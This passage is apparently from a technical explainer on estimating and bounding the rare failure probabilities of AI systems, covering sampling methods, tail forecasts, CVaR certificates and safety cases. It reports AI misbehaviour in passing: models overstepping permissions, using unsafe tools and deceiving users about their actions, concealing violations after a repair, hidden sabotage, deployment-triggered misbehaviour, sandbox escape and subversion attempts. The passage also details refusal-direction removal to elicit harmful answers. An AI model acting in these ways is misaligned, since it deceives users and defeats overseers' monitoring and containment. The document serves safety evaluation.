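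4. They used a tenth of the requests to choose how much of the direction to remove, how much to blend and when to switch. They looked for the combination closest to the ideal Q.

With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate a probability of about 10⁻⁴. It also worked for flattery and invented facts in answers to harmless questions, with a larger gain for flattery, the rarer fault.

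These comparisons only cover probabilities down to about 10⁻⁴, or one harmful answer per 10,000 ordinary samples on average. The researchers also excluded requests for which the ordinary samples contained no harmful answers.

### Failures the altered model does not produce

Suppose a request can lead to two kinds of harmful answer. The original model openly complies with probability 10⁻⁶ and writes secretly sabotaged code with probability 10⁻⁵, so the total probability of a harmful answer, p, is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Removing the refusal direction raises the probability of open compliance to 0.5. Sabotage involves no refusal, so removing the direction does not encourage it. Suppose the altered model writes sabotaged code with probability only 10⁻¹².

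A thousand samples from the altered model then contain about 500 cases of open compliance, each with a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁶, and almost certainly no sabotage. The estimate is 10⁻⁶, with a standard error of about 3 × 10⁻⁸. The 95% interval runs from about 0.94 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.06 × 10⁻⁶, but the true value is 11 times higher than the estimate. Repeating the experiment would give nearly the same figure each time, which could easily be mistaken for confirmation.

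The identity still holds. Sabotage would appear once in a trillion samples with a weight of ten million, and these rare samples would bring the average up to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. If the altered model could never write sabotaged code, even the average would be wrong, because the identity requires Q(x) to be positive for every harmful answer that the original model can give.

Mixing in samples from the original model meets this requirement but hardly helps in practice. If a tenth of the samples came from the original model, sabotage would still appear only once in a million samples. Adding a second altered model, built to encourage sabotage, would solve the problem, but the developer would have to think of sabotage beforehand.

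### Following a trend between two models

Pernice and Aranguri, researchers at MIT and the company Goodfire, also use a less safe version of a model but do not use weights. They start with Qwen 3 4B and a copy with the refusal direction removed. Each model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. They average the two sets of logits in different proportions to produce a series of models between the unsafe copy (t = 0) and the original (t = 1).

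In their data, once the rate of harmful compliance was below about 50%, its logarithm fell in a roughly straight line as t increased. They measure the rate at values of t where compliance is common enough to count, then extend the line to t = 1. For example, if the rate is 10% at t = 0.6 and 1% at t = 0.7, it falls tenfold with each step of 0.1, so the estimate at t = 1 is 10⁻⁵.

Such a line can magnify small errors. With 100 answers at each point, a rate of 1% means one harmful answer. If chance produced two, the measured rate at t = 0.7 would be 2% and the estimate at t = 1 would be 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, sixteen times higher. Using more points on the line reduces this problem.

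Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on HarmBench requests that the original model had refused 100 times in a row. The task was to identify which requests the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. Their method did as well as ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer answers, and better than importance sampling. But they measured success by AUROC, which depends only on how the method ranks the requests, so estimates that were all a thousand times too low would get the same score. The comparison may also be unfair to importance sampling, because their version drew directly from the unsafe copy, without the blending and switching that make weights less variable.

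The straight line comes from one pair of models, and Pernice and Aranguri note that it may not hold elsewhere. It could easily fail for sabotage, because the rate of sabotage might not change at all along a path defined by refusal.

### Forecasts from the riskiest requests

Most of the risk in a deployment may come from a few of its many requests. Extreme value theory, the part of statistics that deals with maxima, provides a way to extrapolate from the riskiest requests in a small sample to the riskiest in a much larger one. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample approximately follow one of three families of distribution, whatever the rest of the data look like. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, use one of these, the Gumbel distribution.

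Let R(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues apply the Gumbel form to a transformed version of this probability, which gives

$$-\ln R(n)=C\,n^{-a}$$

They fit the constants C and a to the ten riskiest requests in the evaluation. Suppose that one request in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves, from −8 to −4, when requests are ten times rarer. If the trend continues, one request in 10,000 has a probability above 10⁻², one in 100,000 above 0.1 and one in a million above about 0.32. An evaluation with one answer to each of 1,000 requests would probably show no harm, but a deployment with a million requests would probably include one that produces harm about a third of the time.

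To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most experiments, the elicitation probability was the probability that a model would output one fixed sentence containing the instructions. They could calculate this probability in a single pass through the model, so they knew the true values even when those were extremely small.

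The Gumbel forecasts, fitted to only the riskiest ten requests, were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50. About 72% were within a factor of ten, so a minority had much larger errors. Fitting a log-normal distribution to all the requests gave an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. The Gumbel forecasts were too low 34% of the time and the log-normal forecasts 72% of the time. Both rates are far above the 5% that a 95% upper limit allows.

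Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output when each request gets one answer. This chance could be high even when no single request had a high elicitation probability. With an evaluation of 1,000 requests, their forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

In a more realistic test, they sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword that signaled useful instructions. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest request would have an elicitation probability above one half. The method also did well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, although a model's answers may not match what it would do when free to act.

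The forecasts fail if a new kind of dangerous request is too rare to appear in the evaluation. Suppose that in an evaluation of 1,000 ordinary requests, R is 10⁻¹⁰ for one request in 100 and 10⁻⁹ for one in 1,000. The exponent shrinks by 10% with each tenfold increase in n, so the forecast for one request in a million is about 3 × 10⁻⁷. But suppose that one request in 100,000 uses an unusual framing that always gets a harmful answer. The evaluation has a 99% chance of missing this framing, and the ten riskiest requests can't be used to predict it. A deployment of a million requests would contain about ten requests with this framing, so the true maximum would be 1 instead of 3 × 10⁻⁷.

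This can happen even when the evaluation and the deployment draw requests from exactly the same distribution, because the evaluation can be too small to reach the part of the tail where the trend changes. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they did not study shifts in the mix of requests or attackers who adapt to the model.

Their tests cover deployments up to about three orders of magnitude larger than the evaluation. They argue that forecasting for billions of requests would take only slightly more extrapolation, because the graph is logarithmic. But going from 1,000 requests to a billion spans six orders of magnitude, and each tenfold increase brings in kinds of request that are ten times rarer.

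### Using the model's activations

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, created a setting for checking estimates of very small probabilities. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, that always choose the most probable next token. The inputs were random strings from eight artificial distributions, such as fragments of Python code or lists of English words. The rare event was the model producing one particular target token next.

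Wu and Hilton obtained the true probabilities by running each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs from each distribution. They then picked targets with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could use only 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. With that many calls, ordinary sampling has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a target with a probability of 10⁻⁹ even once.

Two of their methods apply importance sampling to the inputs. Both use the model's gradients, which show how small input changes affect the target's score, to find tokens that make the target more likely. They then draw those tokens more often and reweight the results. One method adjusts each input position separately and worked better on the smaller models. The other changes one token at a time, taking the rest of the input into account, and worked better on the larger models.

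Activation extrapolation uses the model's activations on ordinary inputs instead of searching for inputs that produce the target. In the more accurate of the two versions, Wu and Hilton record the model's final internal activation on each input and split it into two parts. They then combine every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and count how many of those would produce the target.

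Suppose the target appears only when both parts take unusual values, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. About 6.6 of the recorded activations have the unusual first part and about 6.6 have the unusual second part, so about 43 of the 4.3 billion combinations produce the target. The estimate is therefore 10⁻⁸, which is correct if the two parts are independent. If the unusual values occur together ten times as often as they would if independent, the true probability is 10⁻⁷, ten times the estimate.

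Both importance sampling methods outperformed activation extrapolation. Wu and Hilton still see promise in methods that do not search, because searching is sometimes hopeless. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen hash, so importance sampling would estimate the probability of that hash as 0. Treating the output as random immediately gives a good estimate, 2⁻²⁵⁶.

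A model that misbehaves only when it sees a particular sign that it has been deployed could pose a similar problem. Wu and Hilton suggest defining a distribution wide enough to give every possible deployment input at least a tiny probability, then estimating how often the model would cause a catastrophe on inputs drawn from it. The estimate must be reliable even if the method never finds the sign.

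### Scoring the estimates

Importance sampling's lead depended partly on how Wu and Hilton scored the results. If p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate, their loss is

$$\frac{p}{\hat p}-\ln\frac{p}{\hat p}-1$$

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of 0. Several methods often returned 0, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates before computing the loss, using a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other targets. To make the same adjustment for real catastrophes, a developer would need to know some of their true probabilities, and would then have much less need for the method.

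Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replace this with a loss that stays finite at 0 and needs no adjustment of the estimates:

$$L(p,\hat p)=\int_p^{\hat p}\frac{t-p}{(t+\epsilon)^{k}}\,dt$$

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite, and k sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. With ε = 0, k = 2 gives Wu and Hilton's loss, and k = 1.5 penalizes tenfold underestimates and tenfold overestimates equally. The loss is always lowest at the true probability, so a method gains nothing by deliberately reporting a higher or lower estimate. Parulekar and Liu also weight the results so that the most common targets do not dominate the average.

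### Multilevel splitting

Parulekar and Liu's own method adapts multilevel splitting, which turns one very rare event into a sequence of more common ones. They give each activation a score, the amount by which the target token's logit exceeds the highest logit of any other token. The target appears when the score reaches 0. With rising thresholds L₁, L₂ and so on up to L_K = 0,

$$p=P(s\ge L_1)\times P(s\ge L_2\mid s\ge L_1)\times\cdots\times P(s\ge L_K\mid s\ge L_{K-1})$$

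In a simple version, the calculation starts with 1,000 activations and keeps the 100 with the highest scores. It copies these until there are 1,000 again, then moves each copy at random, rejecting any move that would take its score below the current threshold. Nine rounds reach events with a probability of 0.1⁹ = 10⁻⁹, although each round measures a probability of only one in ten.

The random moves need a description of which activations are plausible. Parulekar and Liu fit one to activations from ordinary inputs, using a distribution with heavier tails than the normal distribution. Errors in this description multiply because the final estimate is a product of conditional probabilities. If each of nine conditional probabilities is 20% too low, the estimate is too low by a factor of about 7.5. The method may also count activations that no actual text can produce.

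On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, importance sampling often returned 0 for the rarest targets. Activation extrapolation tended to overestimate probabilities, especially for the rarest targets. Multilevel splitting was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more across targets. With k = 1.5, it had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with activation extrapolation on the two-layer model. With k = 2, activation extrapolation did better than splitting because its high estimates avoided the heavy penalty for underestimates.

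A method that tends to overestimate is useful to a cautious developer, but it does not provide an upper bound, because nothing guarantees how often it will overestimate on a new model. Parulekar and Liu say their estimates are not certified bounds either. The measured ground-truth values are also uncertain, since at a probability of 10⁻⁹, 4.3 billion inputs contain only about four occurrences of the target, which gives a relative standard error of about 48%. All the tests used single tokens and models with at most four layers.

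### Markov chains over whole answers

Real harm usually depends on a whole answer. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) explored rare answers from TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories. They used a Markov chain, a sequence in which each item is a random modification of the previous one. Among other things, they asked how often the model would write something very hard to read, as measured by a standard index based on the length of words and sentences.

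The chain starts with a 100-token continuation of a story about a rhinoceros. At each step, the model rewrites the text after a random point. If the new version is harder to read, it replaces the current one. If it is easier by d points, it replaces the current one with probability e^(−λd), where λ sets how strongly the chain favors difficult text. At λ = 1, a version that is two points easier has a 13.5% chance of replacing the current one.

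Dorman and colleagues ran chains at many values of λ, along with some ordinary sampling, and combined the results to reconstruct the model's original distribution. They compared this reconstruction with about 4.2 million ordinary samples, which took a similar amount of computing. The two estimates agreed where ordinary samples were plentiful, and the chains reached outcomes orders of magnitude rarer.

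They also used the chains to examine the rare outputs. The hardest texts were often extremely repetitive, such as a made-up name in which one syllable recurred dozens of times. The model gave some of these texts a high probability even though nothing like them appeared in its training data. A developer might not have thought to test for this fault.

Unlike most of the other methods, this one does not need access to a model's weights. An outside researcher could apply it to a commercial model, provided the service lets users have the model continue a partly written answer.

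However, the score has to change gradually. A chain can move toward difficult text because some versions are slightly harder than others. If a judge gives nearly every answer a 0 and a catastrophe a 1, the scores can't guide the chain until it finds a catastrophe by chance. A more detailed score could help, but only if answers with higher scores are closer to catastrophe.

Dorman and colleagues calculate 96% intervals by repeatedly resampling their chains and recomputing the estimate. They warn that interpreting these intervals as true 96% coverage "requires care". Doubling the length of the chains changed some far-tail estimates by nearly their full size, although they expect those estimates to have about the right order of magnitude. If every chain missed the same kind of output, the chains would agree and the interval would be narrow but wrong.

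### From estimates to limits

The table compares the methods. The second column gives the lowest probability at which researchers had direct samples or exact values to compare with a method's estimates, not the smallest estimate the method can produce.

| Method | Lowest probability checked | Access needed | Main assumption | Valid upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling over answers (*Estimating Tail Risks*) | About 10⁻⁴ | Model weights | The altered model often produces every important kind of harmful answer | No |
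| Trend between two models (Pernice and Aranguri) | About 10⁻⁵, by ranking only | Logits of the model and a less safe version | The logarithm of the rate follows a straight line | No |
| Extreme value forecast (Jones and colleagues) | The riskiest of 90,000 requests | Output probabilities or many samples per request | The riskiest requests already follow the trend of the far tail | No |
| Importance sampling over inputs (Wu and Hilton) | About 10⁻⁹ | Model weights and a known input distribution | The search finds the inputs that matter | No |
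| Activation extrapolation (Wu and Hilton) | About 10⁻⁹ | Internal activations | The two parts of an activation are independent | No |
| Multilevel splitting (Parulekar and Liu) | About 10⁻⁹ | Internal activations | The fitted distribution is right in the far tail | No |
| Markov chain (Dorman and colleagues) | About 10⁻⁶ | Answers only | The chains reach every important kind of answer, guided by a gradual score | No, only approximate intervals |

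Importance sampling could give an upper limit if a developer could prove that the altered model makes every harmful answer at least b times as likely as the original model does. The original model's failure rate, p, would then be at most the altered model's failure rate divided by b. With b = 10,000 and 1,000 samples from the altered model without a failure, the rule of three limits the altered model's failure rate to 0.3% and p to 3 × 10⁻⁷. The same number of failure-free samples from the original model would limit p only to 0.3%. But the developer would need a proof about the model instead of more samples, because the condition has to hold for every harmful answer, including kinds nobody has seen.

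A lower limit on p is much easier to get. Importance sampling estimates are never negative, and their average is never above p, because missing a kind of failure can only lower the average. Markov's inequality therefore gives a 95% lower limit of one-twentieth of the estimate, as it does for the average of the test losses. If importance sampling over a representative set of requests gives an estimate of 10⁻⁶, and the judge has raised no false alarms, p is at least 5 × 10⁻⁸ with 95% confidence. That is an average of at least 50 catastrophes per billion uses, which is reason enough not to release the model, even if the altered version missed some failures.

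## When a tail bound adds evidence

A clean test record is evidence against a hypothesis only to the extent that such a record would be unlikely if the hypothesis were true. A million clean tests are strong evidence against a catastrophe probability p of 10⁻⁵ but almost no evidence against one of 10⁻⁹. Well-founded prior confidence in the system can lower the limit on p further. The tail bound is most useful when harms are frequent enough to appear in the tests, or when something outside the model caps them.

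### What a clean record rules out

The chance of n clean tests, (1 − p)ⁿ, is about e^(−np), and it is 1 for a system that can never cause a catastrophe. Suppose an assessor starts with even odds between p = 0 and one other value. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on the other value by the chance of a clean record under it. For n = 1,000,000:

| Alternative to p = 0 | Chance of a clean record | Belief in the alternative, starting from 50% | Expected catastrophes in a billion uses |
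|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.0045% | 0.0045% | 10,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 37% | 27% | 1,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 90% | 47.5% | 100 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 99% | 49.75% | 10 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 99.9% | 49.975% | 1 |

The assessor can practically dismiss p = 10⁻⁵, but belief in p = 10⁻⁹ drops by only 0.025 percentage points. A CVaR certificate can't separate these hypotheses any better, because it is calculated from the same million zeros.

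### Combining tests with prior confidence

A developer may have reasons besides testing to trust a system. Suppose a program can only choose among 200 replies that people have written and checked. An assessor might be 90% confident that it cannot produce a catastrophe, with the other 10% allowing for mistakes in the checking.

Conservative Bayesian inference, which Strigini, Povyakalo, Littlewood, Zhao and colleagues developed for safety-critical software, combines such confidence with a clean test record. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior, with a probability for every possible range of p, and nobody can justify one in detail. The conservative method needs only a few statements, such as "p is 0 with probability 0.9". It then searches all the priors that fit them for the least favorable one:

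1. Put probability 0.9 on p = 0 and the remaining 0.1 on a single value q. Spreading the 0.1 over several values cannot give a worse result, because that result would be a weighted average of the results for single values.
2. Apply Bayes' rule to n clean tests. The chance of a catastrophe on the next use is then

$$\frac{0.1\,q(1-q)^n}{0.9+0.1(1-q)^n}$$

3. Choose the q that makes this as large as possible. The tests would probably have exposed a large q, and a small q adds little risk. The maximum lies near q = 1/n, where q(1 − q)ⁿ is about 0.37/n.

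Leaving out the second term of the denominator can only raise the result, so the chance of a catastrophe on the next use is at most

$$\frac{0.1}{0.9}\times\frac{0.37}{n}\approx\frac{0.04}{n}$$

After a million clean tests, this is 4 × 10⁻⁸. Littlewood and Strigini's observer, who starts in ignorance, would put the chance at about 1/n, or 10⁻⁶, which is 25 times higher. The tests are the same, so the difference comes entirely from the prior. The next table varies only the prior confidence, again with a million clean tests.

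| Prior confidence that p = 0 | Highest chance of a catastrophe on the next use | Highest chance of at least one in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 90% |
| 50% | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 50% |
| 90% | 3.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 9.9% |
| 99% | 3.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.99% |

Without prior confidence, the method gives no limit, because the prior could put all its weight on a high p.

The last column shows that the tests contribute little over a long deployment. At 90% prior confidence, the chance of any catastrophe was at most 10% before testing, and a million clean tests lower that bound only to 9.9%. The least favorable q is now about 7 × 10⁻⁹. A system with that rate passes a million tests 99.3% of the time and almost certainly fails within a billion uses. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) proves the general result that, as the number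 of future uses grows, the conservative probability of no failure falls to the smallest probability, given the test results, that the software is free of faults.

The same paper covers test records that contain failures. A single failure refutes p = 0. If that was the assessor's only prior statement, the conservative conclusion is that p could be close to 1. Further prior statements, such as a probability that p is below 10⁻⁶, prevent this conclusion.

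The prior needs support from evidence other than the clean tests, because the calculation would otherwise count those tests twice. For a language model that samples its words, p = 0 is hard to defend, since ordinary sampling gives every string of words some probability, however small. An assessor could instead be 90% confident that p is at most 10⁻¹¹, but would still need grounds for the 90%. Replacing p = 0 with this bound would add 10⁻¹¹ to the limit for the next use and about one percentage point to the limit for a billion uses.

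All of this assumes independent tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that, when prior evidence is weak, an assessor who doubts this assumption may have to become less confident as clean tests accumulate. For example, suppose that either p = 10⁻⁸ and the tests are independent, or p = 10⁻³ and all tests succeed or fail together because they share a setup. The chance of 100 million clean tests is 37% under the first hypothesis and 99.9% under the second, so a clean record raises the odds on the second, more dangerous hypothesis by a factor of 2.7. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that, with other prior beliefs, an assessor who conservatively allows for dependence is almost as confident as if the tests were independent.

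### Frequent harms of graded severity

A CVaR bound is more informative when the tests contain many losses of different sizes. Suppose an online shop lets an assistant decide on refunds. A wrong decision can cost at most $200, the price of the most expensive item, so a loss of 1 stands for $200. Of 100,000 test conversations, 0.5% have a loss of 0.6, 1.5% have a loss of 0.05, and the rest have no loss.

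At α = 0.01, the larger errors make up half the tail, and the empirical CVaR is 0.325, or $65. The normal approximation that Chen and colleagues use for their toxicity filter gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.345, or $69. The theorem of Mhammedi and colleagues, which holds at any sample size, gives about $110. Using the approximation, the shop can plan for the 10,000 worst conversations in a million to cost no more than about $690,000. The mean cost of $0.75 per conversation does not show how expensive the worst conversations are.

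The approximation is reasonable here because the tests contain 500 of the larger errors, and averaging makes sense because a dollar lost matters the same in a small error as in a large one. The shop still has to check that the test conversations resemble real ones. If the worst 1% of a large sample of real conversations cost $120 on average, the tests did not represent actual use, and the shop should discard the certificate.

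### Comparing two versions

A developer can also use CVaR to choose between versions of a system, preferably by running both on the same requests. Suppose the old version gives 120 bad answers to 10,000 requests, the new version gives 60, and each bad answer has a loss of 0.5. At α = 0.02, the CVaRs are 0.30 and 0.15. If the developer had tested the versions on separate requests, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.033.

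When both versions answer the same requests, many of their failures are on the same ones. If 50 of the new version's 60 bad answers are to requests that the old version also got wrong, the standard error drops to 0.022. The developer then needs fewer than half as many requests for the same precision.

A comparison also tolerates some errors by the judge. If the judge scores every bad answer a tenth too high, both CVaRs rise by a tenth and their order stays the same. The order can change if the judge treats the two versions differently, for example because the new one words bad advice more politely. To check for this, people can label a random sample of answers from both versions. If they found that the judge missed 5% of the old version's bad answers and 60% of the new one's, the apparent improvement would be a measurement error.

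Even a valid comparison covers only the failures that appear in the tests. A lower CVaR can accompany a higher rate of rare catastrophes, as the dilution formula showed.

### Setting a filter

A bound can help set a filter even when the filter causes harm. Suppose an assistant for medical questions refuses whenever a scoring model rates its draft answer too risky. A refusal has a loss of 0.1, because someone goes without help. A good answer has a loss of 0, and a dangerous one has a loss of 0.8. Loosening the filter lowers the loss on some requests and raises it on others.

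Yeh and colleagues prove that their method can handle this for CVaR if the loss on each request moves in only one direction as the filter loosens. The direction can differ between requests. The developer must also choose the trial threshold μ between the largest possible loss at the strictest setting and the target c. Here the strictest setting refuses everything, so the largest possible loss at that setting is 0.1. With a target of 0.2, the developer can set μ = 0.1.

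At α = 0.1, each dangerous answer then counts as 0.1 + 0.7/0.1 = 7.1, every other request counts as 0.1, and the unseen next case counts as 0.1 + 0.9/0.1 = 9.1. If 13 of 999 calibration requests get a dangerous answer, the average is

$$\frac{9.1+13\times 7.1+986\times 0.1}{1000}=0.2$$

The developer can therefore loosen the filter until the 13th dangerous answer gets through, but not the 14th.

The guarantee requires that new requests be exchangeable with the calibration requests. The developer can watch for a change without judging any answers by tracking the share of drafts that the filter passes. If the filter passed 85% of drafts in calibration and passes 97% in use, either the requests or the model's answers have changed, and the developer needs new data to reset the threshold.

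### Near misses

Minor failures can be evidence about catastrophes if both have the same cause. Suppose an agent sometimes goes beyond the task it was given. Usually it opens files it does not need, which has a loss of 0.2, but one in 10,000 of these violations of its task ends in a catastrophe. In a million tests, the agent commits 1,000 minor violations before a repair and 10 after it.

At α = 0.001, the empirical CVaR falls from 0.2 to 0.002, and the level the theorem certifies falls from about 0.37 to 0.05. If the share of violations that end in catastrophe stays the same, p falls a hundredfold, from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹, and the developer can infer the hundredfold drop without knowing the share. A million tests would probably contain no catastrophe before or after the repair, so counting catastrophes would not reveal the improvement.

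OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra relied partly on evidence of this kind. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor and was not always truthful with users about what it had done.

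Deception of that kind can break the link between minor and severe failures. If a repair teaches an agent to conceal small violations, it reduces the number recorded without lowering p. A developer can test the link with simulated tasks in which crossing the boundary would be disastrous. If the agent crosses it as often after the repair as before, the drop in minor violations is not evidence of a lower p. thezvi would also like developers to count an attempt as an incident even if a safeguard stops it or the model strategically abandons it. This would give developers more near misses to learn from.

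### Damage that an outside control limits

When an outside control limits the damage, as a bank's spending limit does, the top of the loss scale can represent the worst possible outcome. Suppose a coding agent works only on a copy of a company's database, and the company restores the copy every night. The agent can destroy at most one day's work, so a loss of 1 represents one working day. After 10,000 clean tests, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the share of tasks with any loss. At α = 0.01, CVaR is then at most 0.03, so the worst 1% of tasks lose an average of at most about 14 minutes of work each. Over 100,000 tasks, the company should expect to lose no more than 30 days' work.

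The calculation fails if the agent can escape the copy, and a single unauthorized connection to another server would show that it can. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from the Hugging Face attack that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. OpenAI now cuts its training clusters off from the internet and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Those attempts test the cap, and the developer needs them in addition to the tests of the agent's ordinary work.

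### The bound inside a safety case

A tail bound can support only part of a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk.

*Safety Cases* (2024) describes how to build the argument. Developers divide the system into subsystems, such as a model together with the classifier that monitors its outputs. For each subsystem, they look for ways it could cause an unacceptable outcome by itself, and argue that it is acceptably unlikely to do so. They then make the same argument for interactions between subsystems. A diagram connects every claim to its evidence.

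A CVaR certificate would support a claim about one subsystem, alongside separate evidence for the judge, the match between test and use, and any cap on harm. Doubts about each of these add to the possible overall risk. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is at most 1% if every assumption holds, and an assessor sees a 10% chance that the judge cannot detect some relevant harm. The overall chance of a catastrophe could then be as high as about 11%. More testing could lower that by at most one percentage point, so the developer should work on the judge next.

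OpenAI has begun to adopt safety cases for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

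OpenAI's guidelines contain some thresholds. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should track whether models recognize tests, set levels that block a run, and have live monitoring with high recall. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, adds that several senior managers should each be able to veto a run, and that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. These accounts mention no numerical limit on the probability or severity of harm. The guidelines cover only training, whereas a limit on catastrophes per billion uses would concern deployment.

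OpenAI's later proposals do not fill this gap, because the thresholds they suggest would measure capability rather than harm. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that in November the company suggested industry-wide thresholds for how capable models may become before safeguards catch up, and proposed measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

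*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes four claims about OpenAI's models that Apollo Research, an outside assessor, is to examine. One is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. The claim includes no numbers, but its strength depends on how many uses were monitored and on the monitor's recall. If a monitor with a recall of 0.5 examined ten million independent uses and found nothing, the rate of attempts would be at most 0.00006% with 95% confidence. If it examined only a thousand, the limit would be 0.6%.

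### For and against quantified guarantees

David Dalrymple and colleagues argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that developers should give quantified guarantees of an AI system's safety, using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification within the world model. The proof may limit the probability of harm rather than rule it out.

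Regulators can compare a limit of this kind with a risk they have decided to tolerate, as they do for aircraft. To prove the limit, developers must also write down their assumptions, so a critic can attack a particular one and calculate what happens without it. A preliminary post from Anthropic that sketches possible safety cases describes a mathematical guarantee as probably infeasible, but says a safety case should ideally still bound the probability of catastrophe.

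Critics worry that people will remember the number and forget the assumptions. The running example's limit of 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ looks precise, but it would be a hundred times higher if the judge caught only 1% of catastrophes. A formal proof has the same weakness if the world model leaves out a way to cause harm. OpenAI attributes part of the difficulty to complexity that emerges at each new level of capability, which would make a world model go out of date quickly. thezvi worries about safety arguments that work through a list of risks, and doubts that meeting all of OpenAI's guidelines would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI.

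A claim without a number still rests on the same assumptions, though. "We tested the model thoroughly and found no subversion" depends on the same judge and test conditions, and the reader can't tell whether "thoroughly" means a hundred tests or a million. The criticism is strongest when the calculation leaves out most of the uncertainty. The shop can describe nearly everything a wrong refund can do, so its $69 figure is useful. Nobody can describe as fully what people might do with a public assistant's answers, so a limit for such a system should always appear with its conditions.

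In that case, a proof could justify the prior used in conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor who was 90% confident in the world model and the specification, for example, could use the proof to justify a 90% prior. A million clean tests would hardly change the remaining 10% doubt if the system will be used a billion times. Reducing that doubt would take a better check of the world model.

### What to report

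A developer who publishes a CVaR certificate should give the following items, shown here for the running example.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tail fraction α | 0.001 |
| Certified level c | 0.038 |
| Failure probability δ | 0.025, counted twice, for 95% confidence |
| Number of tests n | 1,000,000 independent tests of one fixed model, all with zero loss |
| Loss scale | 0 to 1, with examples of outputs that receive 0, 0.1 and 1, and the largest harm that still scores 1 |
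| Judge | The person or model and its version, its recall on planted catastrophes by kind, and its false-alarm rate |
| Input source | Where and when the developer collected the requests, which tools the model had, and whether hired attackers took part |
| Implied limit on p | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ from the certificate and 3 × 10⁻⁶ from direct counting, if the judge gives every catastrophe a loss of 1 |
| Planned uses M | 1,000,000,000, which allows up to 38,000 expected catastrophes under the certificate and 3,000 under direct counting |

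The entries apply to one version of the model with one set of tools, and the developer has to recalculate the last row if the number of uses exceeds M.
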